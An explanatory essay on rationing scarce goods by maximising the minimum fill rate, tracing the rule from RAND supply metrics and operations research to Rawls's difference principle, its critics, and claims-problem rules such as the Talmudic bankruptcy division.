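# Rationing scarce goods by Rawlsian maximin and the minimum fill rate

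## What does it mean to ration by the smallest fill rate?

Rationing means dividing a good among parties who together want more of it than there is. Governments ration vaccines early in a pandemic, food banks ration donated food, and relief agencies ration tents and water after an earthquake. One rule is to compare the share of its demand that each party would receive and make the smallest share as large as possible. Operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan logistics and services, call the share a fill rate and the rule "maximise the minimum fill rate". They usually trace the idea to John Rawls (1921–2002), the American philosopher who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a just society arranges its economic inequalities to benefit those who have least.

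### The rule and a worked example

The supply is the fixed amount of the good, say 100 doses of a vaccine. A claimant is any party that takes a share of it, such as a patient, clinic, county or state. A claimant's demand is the amount the rationer enters for it in the calculation, which may represent a request, a medical need or a debt. The fill rate is the amount the claimant receives divided by its demand, so it runs from 0 (nothing) to 1 (its full demand). The minimum fill rate is the lowest fill rate among all claimants under a given allocation, and the claimant with that rate is the worst-served.

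Write $s$ for the supply, $d_i$ for the demand of claimant $i$ and $x_i$ for the amount that claimant receives. The rationer then chooses the amounts to solve

$$\max_{x}\ \min_{i}\ \frac{x_i}{d_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le x_i \le d_i \ \text{ and } \ \sum_i x_i \le s.$$

The constraints are that nobody receives more than their demand and that the total allocated does not exceed the supply. Manshadi, Niazadeh and Rodilitz (2021), in *Fair Dynamic Rationing*, also assume that the good can be divided into any fraction of a unit, and they set the fill rate of a claimant with zero demand to 1 to avoid dividing by zero.

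Suppose three clinics ask for 20, 60 and 120 doses, but only 100 are available. If the clinics arrive in that order and the rationer serves each in full until the doses run out, the last clinic gets the remaining 20. The table compares that result with the allocation that has the largest minimum fill rate.

| Clinic | Demand | First come, first served | Fill rate | Largest minimum fill rate | Fill rate |
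|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 20 | 1 | 10 | 1/2 |
| Second | 60 | 60 | 1 | 30 | 1/2 |
| Third | 120 | 20 | 1/6 | 60 | 1/2 |

Both allocations use all 100 doses. Moving from one to the other takes 10 doses from the first clinic and 30 from the second, and raises the minimum fill rate from one sixth to one half. The minimum can go no higher, because the clinics want 200 doses in total and raising any clinic above one half would push another below it. When the rationer knows every demand in advance and nothing else restricts the amounts, the maximin allocation gives everyone the same fraction of their demand, which is the supply divided by the total demand, or 1 if there is enough for everyone.

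First come, first served also makes the outcome depend on the order of arrival. If the largest clinic had arrived first, it would have taken all 100 doses and the other two would have received none, making the minimum fill rate zero. The allocation of 10, 30 and 60 is the same in any order. But in the original order, first come, first served fully meets two clinics' demands, while equal fill rates fully meet none. If half of a clinic's doses does much less than half the good, that is a loss the minimum fill rate doesn't account for.

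### From the worst-off group to the worst-served claimant

Rawls's difference principle applies to a society's economic institutions. It requires economic and social inequalities to be "to the greatest benefit of the least-advantaged members of society", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*. The encyclopedia illustrates the principle with hypothetical economies. In one, the poorest group has a lifetime-average income of 30,000. In another, it has 20,000, although the middle and top groups are richer than in the first. The difference principle favors the first economy.

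The maximin criterion is more general. It holds that the best distribution is the one whose worst position is highest, without specifying what counts as a position (income, health, doses received) or who holds one. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) told an audience of economists that, despite the shared name, the criterion and the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things". Under the rule, an individual facing a gamble should pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, while the criterion concerns how much different people end up with.

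To apply the maximin criterion, a rationer needs a number for each claimant's position. According to the encyclopedia's supplement, *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, Rawls used income and wealth, and identified the least advantaged as the lowest income class, with unskilled workers as an early example. That measure doesn't help an official who has 100 doses to hand out by Friday and can't change anyone's lifetime income. Raw dose counts also work badly, because 20 doses is everything the first clinic asked for but only a sixth of what the third asked for.

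The fill rate seems to provide the measure of well-being that maximin needs. The rationer can calculate it from two figures already at hand, the amount a claimant demanded and the amount allocated. It puts large and small claimants on one scale and works equally well for ventilators and pounds of rice. Manshadi and colleagues explicitly set each claimant's utility (the economist's term for how well off someone is) equal to its fill rate, to allow for differences in the size of demands. They call the resulting objective "in the spirit of Rawlsian justice". Under this definition, the worst-off claimant is the one with the lowest fill rate, which anyone can check with simple arithmetic.

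That substitution matters because the clinic with the lowest fill rate might serve the richest and healthiest district in the city. An official who raised its fill rate at the expense of a clinic in a poor district would satisfy the formula but move doses away from the people Rawls had in mind. Well-being and fill rate are easy to confuse in ordinary prose. A summary of the research from Chicago Booth, the business school where Niazadeh teaches, describes the aim as maximising the well-being of the worst-off communities, but the quantity in the model is the share of each claimant's demand that the rationer meets. Rawls's argument also concerned the institutions of a whole society, so it is an open question how much it supports a rule for dividing a shipment.

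### Where the fill rate came from

Fill rates began as a measure of warehouse performance. *Alternative Measures of Supply Performance* (Brooks, Gillen and Lu, 1969) is a memorandum on the supply of spare parts at air bases, published by the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. It defines the fill rate as the number of units a base issued on demand over some period, such as a year, divided by the number demanded over the same period. The Air Force already used the fill rate to measure base supply, and RAND liked it because it was easy to compute.

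The memorandum mostly criticises the fill rate. The measure ignores how long people wait. For example, a base that never had a part on the shelf, but always got one within three minutes, would score zero and still be very well run. The fill rate is also hard to relate to the purpose of the parts, which is to keep aircraft able to fly. When Brooks and colleagues compared four ways of choosing what to stock, the policy that maximised the fill rate was the least satisfactory at limiting the number of grounded aircraft. The four policies did about equally well when the stock budget was generous, but their results differed more as it shrank. So the fill rate was least useful as a guide under scarcity, which is a problem for its later use in rationing.

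RAND also used the fill rate as a single figure for a whole supply system. For the three clinics, it is 100 doses issued over 200 demanded, or one half, under both first come, first served and the equal division, so it doesn't show who went short. Judging fairness required computing a separate fill rate for each recipient and comparing them.

Researchers at Northwestern University applied this idea to nonprofit distribution in the 2010s. Lien, Iravani and Smilowitz (2014), in *Sequential Resource Allocation for Nonprofit Operations*, observe that a policy that maximises profit may treat customers very unequally. They propose that a nonprofit organisation instead maximise the expected value of the lowest fill rate, where each customer's fill rate is the amount allocated divided by the demand observed. They chose this objective because raising the lowest fill rate should make service more equal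 and also discourage the organisation from leaving supplies unused. Balcik, Iravani and Smilowitz (2014), in *Multi-vehicle sequential resource allocation for a nonprofit distribution system*, studied several vehicles carrying surplus food from restaurants and grocery stores to soup kitchens and homeless shelters.

In the spring of 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, American states were asking the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for equipment from the Strategic National Stockpile. FEMA had to decide how much to send immediately and how much to hold back for states where the disease would peak later. Its initial formula gave states a fixed percentage of their estimated needs, which is effectively a fill rate. According to Chicago Booth's summary, FEMA also gave priority to medical facilities in danger of running out within 72 hours, a rule based on urgency rather than the fraction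 of need met. Manshadi and colleagues used this episode as their main example. More recent work, such as *Sequential Fair Allocation and Routing in Nonprofit Operations* (Gao, Iravani and Sinclair, 2026), applies the fill rate to food banks, vaccine distribution and disaster relief.

RAND's complaint that the fill rate ignores waiting time does not apply to the relief models. At an air base, an unfilled demand is a delay, because the part arrives eventually. In the relief models, each claimant gets one allocation and the supply does not grow, so the shortfall is final. Manshadi and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that a wave of infection may last a few weeks, while replenishing a stock of ventilators can take months. RAND's other complaint still applies, because a fill rate of one half does not show how many patients recover, just as it did not show how many aircraft could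 take off.

### A ratio, a minimum and a denominator

Using the formula involves three substantive choices that are easy to miss. The rationer measures service by a ratio, uses demand as the denominator, and judges an allocation by the smallest ratio. A rationer could reasonably choose differently on any of these, and the three clinics would then get different numbers of doses.

Maximin can favour different allocations when it is applied to doses received or doses missing instead of the ratio. If the rationer tried to make the smallest number of doses received as large as possible, first come, first served would do as well as any other allocation. Every clinic gets at least 20 doses under it, and the minimum cannot exceed 20 because the first clinic wants only 20. If the rationer instead tried to make the largest shortfall in doses as small as possible, the clinics would receive 0, 20 and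 80. They would be 20, 40 and 40 doses short, and the smallest clinic would get nothing. Manshadi and colleagues contrast their approach with research that equalises amounts regardless of differences in need, and Gao and colleagues mention work that applies maximin to shortfalls.

Judging by the minimum is just as contestable. If we add up the three fill rates instead, first come, first served scores 2⅙ and the equal division scores 1½. No allocation scores higher than first come, first served, because a dose adds a twentieth to the first clinic's fill rate and only a 120th to the third's, so the sum favours clinics that asked for little. Gao and colleagues measure unfairness by the gap between the highest and lowest fill rates. The equal division brings that gap to zero, but so does giving every clinic nothing, so the gap needs a separate measure of efficiency alongside it. The minimum fill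 rate doesn't need one in this case, because it is zero when no clinic gets any doses.

*A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) points out that once a maximin objective has raised the worst position as high as it can go, it takes no account of anyone else who is badly off. Suppose the third clinic's refrigerator holds only 24 doses, which caps its fill rate at one fifth. Giving the other two clinics 20 and 56 doses then scores the same as giving them 4 and 12, with 60 doses left over.

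The denominator matters most in practice, because somebody has to supply it. Lien and colleagues divide by the demand that the distributor observes on reaching each site. American food banks often use a different denominator. The national network, Feeding America, requires its member food banks to document that they distribute donated food nearly equitably. One of the largest members, the Food Bank of Central and Eastern North Carolina, serves 34 counties through more than 900 local agencies. For such food banks, *Multi-Period Donation Allocation for Food Banks under Stochastic Capacity and Supply* (Orgut, Ivy and colleagues, 2026) defines a county's fair share by its food-insecure population. A county with a tenth of the region's food-insecure people should get a tenth of the food distributed, and it cannot enlarge its share by asking for more.

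In the three-clinic example, the allocation can depend heavily on whether fill rates are measured against requests or need. Suppose the third clinic asked for 120 doses but has only 80 patients who need one, while the other two asked for exactly what they need. Measuring fill rates against requests gives the third clinic 60 doses, enough for three quarters of its patients, while the other clinics can treat half of theirs. Measuring against need gives every clinic a fill rate of five eighths and reduces the third clinic's allocation to 50 doses.

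## Does Rawls's difference principle apply to rationing?

Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (first published in 1971), applied the difference principle to the "basic structure" of society, meaning its main political, economic and social institutions taken together, and not to the division of a single shipment. Whether the principle also supports a rule for dividing vaccine depends on the arguments behind it, and on how many of them still hold for a single stock of goods rather than an economy.

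### What the principle governs

Rawls's example compares people born into the entrepreneurial class with people born into the class of unskilled labourers, who have worse prospects. Rawls held that this inequality is just only if reducing it would leave the labourers even worse off. That might happen if high rewards encourage entrepreneurs to invest and innovate in ways that eventually raise labourers' prospects. He thought anyone defending the inequality has to make an argument of this kind, but he did not claim that economies actually work this way.

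The difference principle compares what representative members of different social positions can expect over a whole life. Rawls measured those expectations in primary goods, which are the rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth that a rational person wants whatever else they want. Higher-priority parts of his theory guarantee equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, so the difference principle mostly regulates income, wealth and positions of authority. Rawls counted goods rather than happiness because he thought citizens could agree in public on a list of things everyone needs, but not on how well each other's lives were going.

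Applying the difference principle doesn't take much information. One has to identify the worst-off group and then ask which arrangement is best for it. How far ahead the others are doesn't matter. Rawls suggested defining the worst-off group either by the position of unskilled workers or as everyone with less than half the median income and wealth. He admitted that any such definition is somewhat ad hoc.

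To simplify his theory, Rawls assumed that everyone's physical needs and mental capacities fall within the normal range, "so that the questions of health care and mental capacity do not arise". He wanted to settle first what is just among people who take a full part in society throughout their lives, and he thought hard medical cases would distract from that. The difference principle was therefore not designed for rationing medical goods such as ventilators and vaccines.

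### The maximin rule and the original position

In the book, Rawls reserved the name "maximin criterion" for the rule of choice under uncertainty, partly because he feared that applying it to his distributive principle would make readers think the principle rested on an extreme dread of risk. By 1974 he had accepted the economists' use of the name for the principle, but he defended the principle to them with reasons meant to be completely independent of that rule.

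The book does use the maximin rule as one argument, though. Rawls imagined a meeting, the original position, at which people choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, their talents or their idea of a good life. They therefore choose under uncertainty. To show how the maximin rule handles such choices, Rawls gave a small table of gains and losses in hundreds of dollars.

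| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −7 | 8 | 12 | −7 |
| Second | −8 | 7 | 14 | −8 |
| Third | −5 | 6 | 8 | −5 |

The rule selects the third decision because its worst result, a loss of $500, is the least bad. If the three circumstances were equally likely, that decision would bring in $300 on average and each of the others about $433, so the protection costs about $133 on average. Rawls agreed that the rule is a poor guide in general. He thought it reasonable when the choosers have no sound basis for estimating probabilities, care little for anything above the minimum the rule secures, and would find some results of the alternatives intolerable. He argued that the original position comes close to meeting all three conditions. Behind the veil of ignorance, the choosers cannot estimate the odds. His principles guarantee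 a satisfactory minimum, including equal liberties, which nobody would want to gamble with. A rival principle such as maximising total utility might, in some conditions, permit serious losses of liberty for the sake of greater benefits to others.

The economist John Harsanyi rejected this argument in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). He asked the reader to imagine living in New York with two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one in the city and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst result of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so the maximin rule requires staying in New York, however small the risk and however much better the job. Harsanyi also argued that nobody can avoid using probabilities, because a person who follows the rule behaves as if the worst result were nearly certain, even if they never write down a number.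 He thought people in the original position should give themselves an equal chance of being anybody and choose the society with the highest average utility.

The argument gives little support for using the minimum fill rate, whoever is right about whole societies. Take the three clinics that asked for 20, 60 and 120 doses when there were only 100, and suppose each dose would treat one patient. Let the 200 patients choose a rule before they know which clinic is theirs. They know the odds exactly, so the first of Rawls's conditions fails. The guaranteed minimum is also unsatisfactory, since for an individual patient it is no dose. Under both first come, first served and equal fill rates, 100 of the 200 patients get a dose, so each patient has the same one-half chance and the same worst result. Neither the maximin rule nor Harsanyi's averaging therefore gives them a reason to prefer equal fill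 rates. Only the clinics would have such a reason if they were choosing, because each would fear being left with a sixth of its order under first come, first served.

### Reciprocity

Rawls's other main argument doesn't depend on caution. Nobody in the original position can reasonably expect more than an equal share, and nobody has reason to accept less, so the obvious first proposal is equal division. But they have no reason to refuse an inequality that would make everyone better off. Those who gain least from the inequality have, in effect, a veto. On this account, the difference principle states terms on which the lucky and the unlucky can both be asked to cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes Rawls as grounding economic justice in social cooperation and reciprocity. In his reply to the critics Alexander and Musgrave, Rawls (1974) accordingly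 treated risk aversion as a consequence of his argument, not an assumption.

Suppose a society has two groups of equal size and can choose among three tax systems. The first taxes so heavily that both groups end up with 10. The second leaves the better-off group with 30 and the worse-off with 20. The third, with lower taxes, gives them 50 and 18. The difference principle selects the second, although the third has a higher average, 34 against 25.

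In his last restatement of the theory, in 2001, Rawls pictured the parties starting from equality and moving by stages towards greater inequality. Everyone gains until the worse-off group reaches its peak of 20, where the parties stop because any further step would enrich one group at the other's expense. Publicity matters to this version of the argument because the better-off hold most positions of authority and could push for more. By openly endorsing a principle that stops at the peak, they show the worse-off that they accept fair terms.

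Michael Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, finds a gap in this reasoning. Equality is a sensible benchmark, but Rawls gives no reason to move away from it in small steps. The intermediate points are just different tax rates, and a society could compare 10 and 10 directly with 50 and 18, where both groups also gain. Mutual benefit measured from equality therefore gives no basis for choosing between the second and third systems. Otsuka also argues that self-interested people behind the veil, with an equal chance of being anyone, would choose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum for the poorest.

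Otsuka nevertheless defends the difference principle by a different route. He compares the complaints that two people could make against each other, rather than asking what one person would choose in ignorance. A move from the second system to the third benefits those who would have been ahead anyway, and it is hard to justify to the people who lose by it, who would have been behind even without the loss. Otsuka illustrates the method with Thomas Nagel's case of parents with one healthy and one disabled child. Moving to the city would give the healthy child a well-being of 20 and the disabled child 10, and moving to the suburbs would give them 25 and 6. The total is one higher in the suburbs, but the disabled child has the stronger claim, being much worse off in either place. If there were only one child, with an even chance of turning out healthy or disabled, the suburbs would be the better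 choice, averaging 15.5 against 15, because there would be no second child to complain. Otsuka thinks reasoning behind a veil misses something because it treats the family with two children like the family with one.

Of the arguments for the difference principle, this one applies best to rationing. Nagel's parents aren't dividing anything that their children produced, so the complaint doesn't rely on a joint product as Rawls's reciprocity does. The clinic that gets 20 of its 120 doses can complain that it went short so that others could receive everything they asked for. But the disabled child's complaint is strong because the child is worse off in life. The clinic's complaint is as strong only if its patients are worse off too, and a low fill rate doesn't establish that.

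### Dividing a given stock

Rawls called the rationer's problem allocative justice and put it outside his theory. In section 14 of the book, he says it applies when someone must divide a given collection of goods "among definite individuals with known desires and needs", who did not produce the goods and do not already cooperate with each other. Mandle and Reidy (2014), in *Allocative justice*, give the example of a wealthy person deciding which charities to name in her will. No charity has a prior claim on the money, so she can weigh how important each one's work is and how far her legacy would go. Rawls contrasts this with judging shares by the procedure that produced them. If several people make a series of fair bets, the final distribution of cash is fair whatever it turns out to be, because there is no independent standard to check it against. He wanted shares of income to be settled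 the same way, by setting up just institutions, letting people act within the rules, and accepting the holdings that result.

Rawls thought it natural in such cases to share goods according to desires and needs, or even to maximise total satisfaction. "Justice becomes a kind of efficiency, unless equality is preferred", he wrote. He doesn't list the difference principle as an option. Under his theory, the abstract question of whether one division of a stock among known people is better than another has no answer.

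Rawls returned to this point when answering an objection. The principle seems to imply that a gain of a billion dollars for the rich is just if it brings the poorest an extra penny, and unjust if it costs them a penny. Rawls replied that a theory of justice isn't about handing out amounts at will among given individuals. In a competitive economy with open opportunities, he argued, the gains of the better-off cover things like training costs and tend to shrink as more people acquire skills, so such trade-offs never come up. A relief agency can't give that reply, because a warehouse manager really can send the goods out in almost any combination.

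Some rationing may not be allocative in Rawls's sense. Surplus restaurant food on its way to homeless shelters fits his description of allocation fairly well. The American Strategic National Stockpile doesn't, since taxpayers in every state paid for it and the states belong to one political society. Their citizens could say that the stockpile's ventilators are a product of cooperation, so everyone has a claim on them.

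That is a fair point, but accepting it means applying the rest of Rawls's theory too, including the parts that don't favour equal fill rates. The stockpile would then be judged as an institution (who pays, how much it holds, when it releases equipment) by how it affects the lifetime prospects of the poorest citizens. The best system by that test might send extra ventilators to poor states. Rawls also held that people's entitlements follow from the public rules under which they have acted in good faith. If the government announces that every state will receive the same percentage of its need, and hospitals plan accordingly, it owes them that percentage, but a different rule would have created a different entitlement.

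### The antibiotic and the question of scale

The best-known case in Harsanyi's critique of Rawls, written in May 1973, is about rationing. A doctor has two patients, both critically ill with pneumonia, and enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy and would recover fully with the drug. The second has terminal cancer, and the drug would prolong that patient's life by several months. Harsanyi took the difference principle to require giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is less fortunate. He thought utilitarianism and common sense both required giving it to the first patient, because it would do that patient much more good.

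Harsanyi reads the difference principle as favouring the worst-off person in two more cases, however little they gain and however much others lose. In the first, a society has met everyone's material needs and has a surplus that it can't split. It can spend the surplus on teaching higher mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and a consuming interest in the subject, or on training that might teach a person with a severe intellectual disability to tie their shoelaces. In the second, a treatment would improve a disabled person's condition very slightly, but paying for it would deprive some of the most brilliant members of society of any higher education.

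Rawls had defended this kind of priority by appealing to Kant's principle that people should treat one another as ends and not only as means. Harsanyi answered that giving the drug to someone else doesn't use the cancer patient as a means, because the patient only fails to receive a resource they had no prior right to. He added that if favouring a person with a great need did count as using a person with a small one, then favouring the person with the small need would be a worse offence against the other.

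Rawls replied in his 1974 paper that the criterion was not meant for small-scale situations, such as how a doctor should treat patients or a university its students. He called it "a macro not a micro principle".

In a postscript published with the critique in 1975, Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense". He enlarged the example from two patients to a country's medical staff and budget, which could go first to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill. In a large country, that choice affects several hundred thousand people at any time. He made the same point about education budgets. If moral principles change with the number of people involved, he asked, at what number do they change, and why at that number? The economist Kenneth Arrow, who had his own objection about costly medical treatment, thought that maximin and utilitarianism would have similar consequences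 in the real world and that maximin would be unacceptable if they didn't. Harsanyi agreed with the second claim but thought that the two did diverge in important cases.

Harsanyi is right that the number of people involved can't determine whether the difference principle applies, and "macro" was an unfortunate word. Rawls's own book contains a better distinction, between designing institutions and dividing a stock on which nobody has a prior claim. Harsanyi's antibiotic is clearly a case of dividing a stock, since he says the patients have no prior rights to it. But his enlarged case is about how a country organises its medical services, which is clearly an institutional question. Rawls still avoids a bad conclusion there because he assumes that everyone's health is normal. That assumption puts health care outside the scope of the difference principle, which is a problem for anyone who wants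 to cite him on rationing.

Harsanyi's reading also conflicts with Rawls's index of primary goods, under which terminal illness doesn't put a patient in the least advantaged group. If the otherwise healthy pneumonia patient is an unskilled labourer and the cancer patient is a banker, the labourer is the less advantaged one.

The minimum fill rate gives yet another answer. Each patient demands one course of the drug, and only one exists. If the doctor can't split it, one patient's fill rate is zero whoever receives it, so the rule ranks both choices equally. If the doctor can split it, the rule prescribes half a course each, which may save neither. Harsanyi's complaint about absolute priority for the sickest doesn't apply to this rule, because it takes no account of how sick anyone is.

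### Individual patients

Harsanyi asked why a basic moral principle should not apply in hospitals. In a 2019 book on health-care priorities, the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö used a similar thought to argue for applying maximin there. He conceded that Rawls was unwilling to apply his view to individual cases, but argued, in passages that the philosopher Quinn Hiroshi Gibson (2021) quotes and answers, that anyone faithful to Rawls's reasons should do so anyway. On Tännsjö's account, the reason behind the theory is that persons are separate, each with one life to live, so a gain to one cannot make up for a loss to another. That reason would apply to patients on a ward as well as to citizens choosing a constitution.

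The theory Tännsjö built from this gives absolute priority to the person with the least happiness over a whole life, and breaks ties by comparing the next least happy. It prefers three people at 6, 6 and 2 to three people at 55, 5 and 2, because the lowest figure is the same in both groups and the second lowest is higher in the first. Tännsjö, a utilitarian, included the theory because he wanted practical conclusions that would follow whichever of several theories was true, such as spending less on marginal extensions of life and more on mental illness.

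Gibson accepts that Rawls believed in the separateness of persons but denies that this belief leads to maximin, since it is compatible with many principles. Rawls reached his own only by adding that people have an equal initial claim on what they produce together, that luck in birth or talent shouldn't defeat that claim, and that the terms of cooperation must be justifiable to each participant. So Gibson sees the difference principle as a standard for justifying social arrangements, which doesn't directly determine how much each patient should get. Gibson's Rawlsian approach to health care is to check whether the priorities came from fair procedures that treat everyone as free and equal.

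The example of the three clinics supports Gibson's point about the separateness of persons. Moving from first come, first served to equal fill rates helps the third clinic but hurts the other two. If a gain to some can never make up for a loss to others, the official can't defend that move or the opposite one. To choose between the two rules, the official needs the additional premise that losses matter less when they fall on the better-served, and the separateness of persons doesn't supply it.

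Gibson acknowledges that this alternative doesn't immediately tell anyone how to divide scarce goods, but argues that this isn't a reason to set it aside. That may be right for a theory of justice. For an official with 100 doses, though, it means that a fairly chosen committee could adopt equal fill rates, priority for the sickest or a lottery, and be equally faithful to Rawls in each case. Gibson also leaves open whether health-care institutions belong to the basic structure, since philosophers disagree on whether the test is profound influence on people's lives or the force of law. One prominent extension of Rawls to medicine, by the philosopher Norman Daniels, doesn't rely on the difference principle. Daniels ties health care to equality of opportunity because he considers the two goods intimately connected.

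### Four substitutions

Someone who sets out from the difference principle and wants to arrive at the minimum fill rate has to change it in four places.

Applying the difference principle to rationing requires replacing Rawls's social groups with claimants. Rawls's groups are starting places in life, which affect the people born into them for decades. A claimant may be a county or a hospital that includes both rich and poor people, and it may be the worst served this week and first in line next month. Two states can also have the same fill rate while a hospital in one of them receives nothing.

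Applying the difference principle to the rationing of one good reduces the index of primary goods to that good. A family short of vaccine counts as worst off even if it is rich in everything else, and a family that lacks other goods gets no extra vaccine to compensate. Rawls used a broad index so that "least advantaged" would refer to a person's overall position. With a single good, the worst-off claimant can differ from one commodity to the next.

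The minimum fill rate also replaces the level of life prospects with the share of demand that is met. Suppose two households each receive 10 kilograms of rice, but one asked for 10 and the other for 40. Their fill rates are 1 and 1/4. In Rawls's terms they received the same amount, and the second is not worse off for having wanted more. He explicitly refused to measure people's positions by how far they satisfy their desires, and he expected them to adjust their aims to their circumstances. Dividing by demand comes close to the kind of measure he rejected. It is easier to defend if the second household asked for 40 kilograms because it has more people to feed, but Rawls left out such differences in need by assuming that everyone's needs fall within a normal range.

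The last change, from a growing product to a fixed stock, is the most serious obstacle to applying the difference principle to rationing. In the two-group economy, inequality raised the worse-off group from 10 to 20 because total output grew from 20 to 50. If the total is fixed at 20, any division that gives one group more than 10 leaves the other with less, so equal division gives the largest possible minimum. The same is true for doses, fill rates or anything else that a rationer can move from one claimant to another. As long as anyone is above the minimum, the rationer can raise it by transferring a little from them to those at the bottom. Unless something blocks the transfer, such as a refrigerator too small to hold more doses, this can continue until everyone is equal. With a fixed stock, maximin therefore reduces to equality of whatever the rationer has decided to measure, and it doesn't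 determine what that should be.

Unlike plain equality, the difference principle allows inequalities that benefit the worst-off. When the stock is fixed, no inequality can do that, so both principles lead to an equal division of the doses. Rawls's parties proposed equal division at the outset, before they had any reason to consider the difference principle.

The difference principle's permission for inequality becomes useful again if the allocation can affect the supply. Suppose the first clinic, which wants 20 doses, serves the workers at the vaccine plant, and vaccinating all of them keeps the plant open long enough to make 50 more doses. The official gives that clinic its full 20. The other two clinics then share 130 doses against a demand of 180, which gives each a fill rate of 13/18, or about 72 percent, compared with 50 percent under strict equality at the start. The inequality makes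 the other clinics better off, which is the argument Rawls made about entrepreneurs. Here "Rawlsian" describes the reasoning as well as the formula, even though the measure is still a fill rate.

In the ordinary case, "Rawlsian" describes only the formula. The habit of judging an arrangement by its lowest position comes from Rawls, as does the preference for a measure that everyone can check in public, but most of his arguments for the difference principle don't carry over to rationing. The argument from the maximin rule gives patients no reason to prefer equal fill rates, and the argument from reciprocity concerns people who produce something together. Otsuka's comparison of complaints could apply to a fixed stock, but it requires knowing who is worse off in life. Manshadi and colleagues accurately describe their objective as "in the spirit of" Rawlsian justice. The rule is analogous to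 the difference principle, and a rationer who adopts it needs some other reason to think that claimants with unequal demands should receive equal fractions of what they demand.

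## Why does the criterion give everyone the same fraction?

With known demands and no other restrictions, it follows from arithmetic that equal fractions are the only way to maximize the minimum fill rate. The result also depends on the decision to compare fractions in the first place.

### The proof

Let $D$ be the total demand, and suppose the supply $s$ is too small to cover it. Take any allocation and call its minimum fill rate $m$. Every claimant receives at least $m$ times their demand, so

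$$s \;\ge\; \sum_i x_i \;\ge\; \sum_i m\,d_i \;=\; mD, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad m \le \frac{s}{D}.$$

No allocation can have a minimum fill rate above $s/D$. Giving everyone that fraction of their demand achieves this rate and uses up the supply. No other allocation does as well, because if one claimant had more than $s/D$ of their demand and nobody had less, the amounts would add up to more than the supply. When the supply covers the total demand, everyone receives all they asked for and the minimum is 1.

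The ratio $s/D$ is the figure that RAND calculated for a whole supply system. If the rationer hands out everything, it is also the average of the claimants' fill rates, weighted by demand. Moving doses between claimants doesn't change that average. The lowest fill rate can't be above the average, and it equals the average only when all the fill rates are the same, so the minimum is highest when everyone gets the same fraction.

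So the choice to maximise the minimum matters less here than it seems to. A rationer who handed out everything and then made the highest fill rate as low as possible would reach the same allocation, as would one who handed out everything and minimised the gap between highest and lowest. Leximin, which breaks ties by looking at the second-worst position, also gives this allocation because there are no ties to break. Since so many attitudes to inequality lead to equal fractions, the choice that needs defending is the use of fill rates to measure each recipient's position.

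### Three things to equalise

Economists study that choice as the claims problem. Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, dates its formal study to a 1982 paper by Barry O'Neill, who collected ancient and medieval examples of such disputes and proposed a mathematical model of them. The model consists of a supply, a list of claimants, and the amount each claimant is entitled to, which corresponds to the demand. A rule must specify one division for every possible combination of supply and demands. The division must use up the supply, give nobody more than their demand, and take nothing away from anybody.

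The best-known example comes from the Babylonian Talmud, an ancient source of Jewish law. A man dies owing 100, 200 and 300 to three creditors. Suppose he leaves only 200. The table shows how three common rules divide it.

| Debt | Proportional rule | Fill rate | Equal-awards rule | Fill rate | Equal-losses rule | Fill rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.3 | 33% | 66.7 | 67% | 0 | 0% |
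| 200 | 66.7 | 33% | 66.7 | 33% | 50 | 25% |
| 300 | 100 | 33% | 66.7 | 22% | 150 | 50% |

Each creditor receives $\lambda d_i$ under the proportional rule, the smaller of $d_i$ and $\lambda$ under the equal-awards rule, and $d_i - \lambda$, or nothing if that is negative, under the equal-losses rule. In each case the rationer chooses $\lambda$ so that the payments add up to the supply. Here $\lambda$ is one third for the proportional rule, 66.7 for equal awards and 150 for equal losses.

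Each of these rules is the maximin choice for some measure of a creditor's position. If the measure is the amount received, the equal-awards rule is best, because its smallest payment is 66.7, against 33.3 under the proportional rule and 0 under equal losses. If the measure is the fill rate, the proportional rule is best, because its lowest fill rate is one third, against two ninths under equal awards and 0 under equal losses. If the measure is the shortfall, the equal-losses rule is best, because its largest shortfall is 150, while the largest creditor is 200 short under the proportional rule and 233.3 short under equal awards.

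Plain maximin is enough for fill rates and for shortfalls, but in general it takes leximin to pick out equal awards. The three clinics want 20, 60 and 120 doses, and there are 100. Plain maximin on doses received is met once each clinic has 20, but the equal-awards rule leaves the first clinic at 20 and raises the other two together, which gives 20, 40 and 40.

The Talmud gives the creditors 50, 75 and 75, which matches none of these divisions, and commentators struggled for centuries to explain why. *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud* (Aumann and Maschler, 1985) explains the division using another Talmudic passage, about two people holding a garment. One claims all of it and the other claims half. The second person concedes the half he doesn't claim, and they split the disputed half equally, so they get three quarters and one quarter. In the Talmud's division,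 every pair of creditors splits their combined share by this rule. For example, the smallest and middle creditors receive 125 between them. The smallest can claim only 100 of that and so concedes 25, and splitting the remaining 100 equally leaves them with 50 and 75.

Aumann and Maschler showed that only one rule has this property for every pair in every case. It follows equal awards until each creditor has half their debt, then equal losses. They suggested a psychological reason for the switch, which is that creditors who will get less than half tend to write the debt off and count what they receive, while those who will get more than half count what they lose. When the estate is half the total debt, the rule pays everyone half their debt, as the proportional rule does. When the estate is 200, its lowest fill rate is only a quarter.

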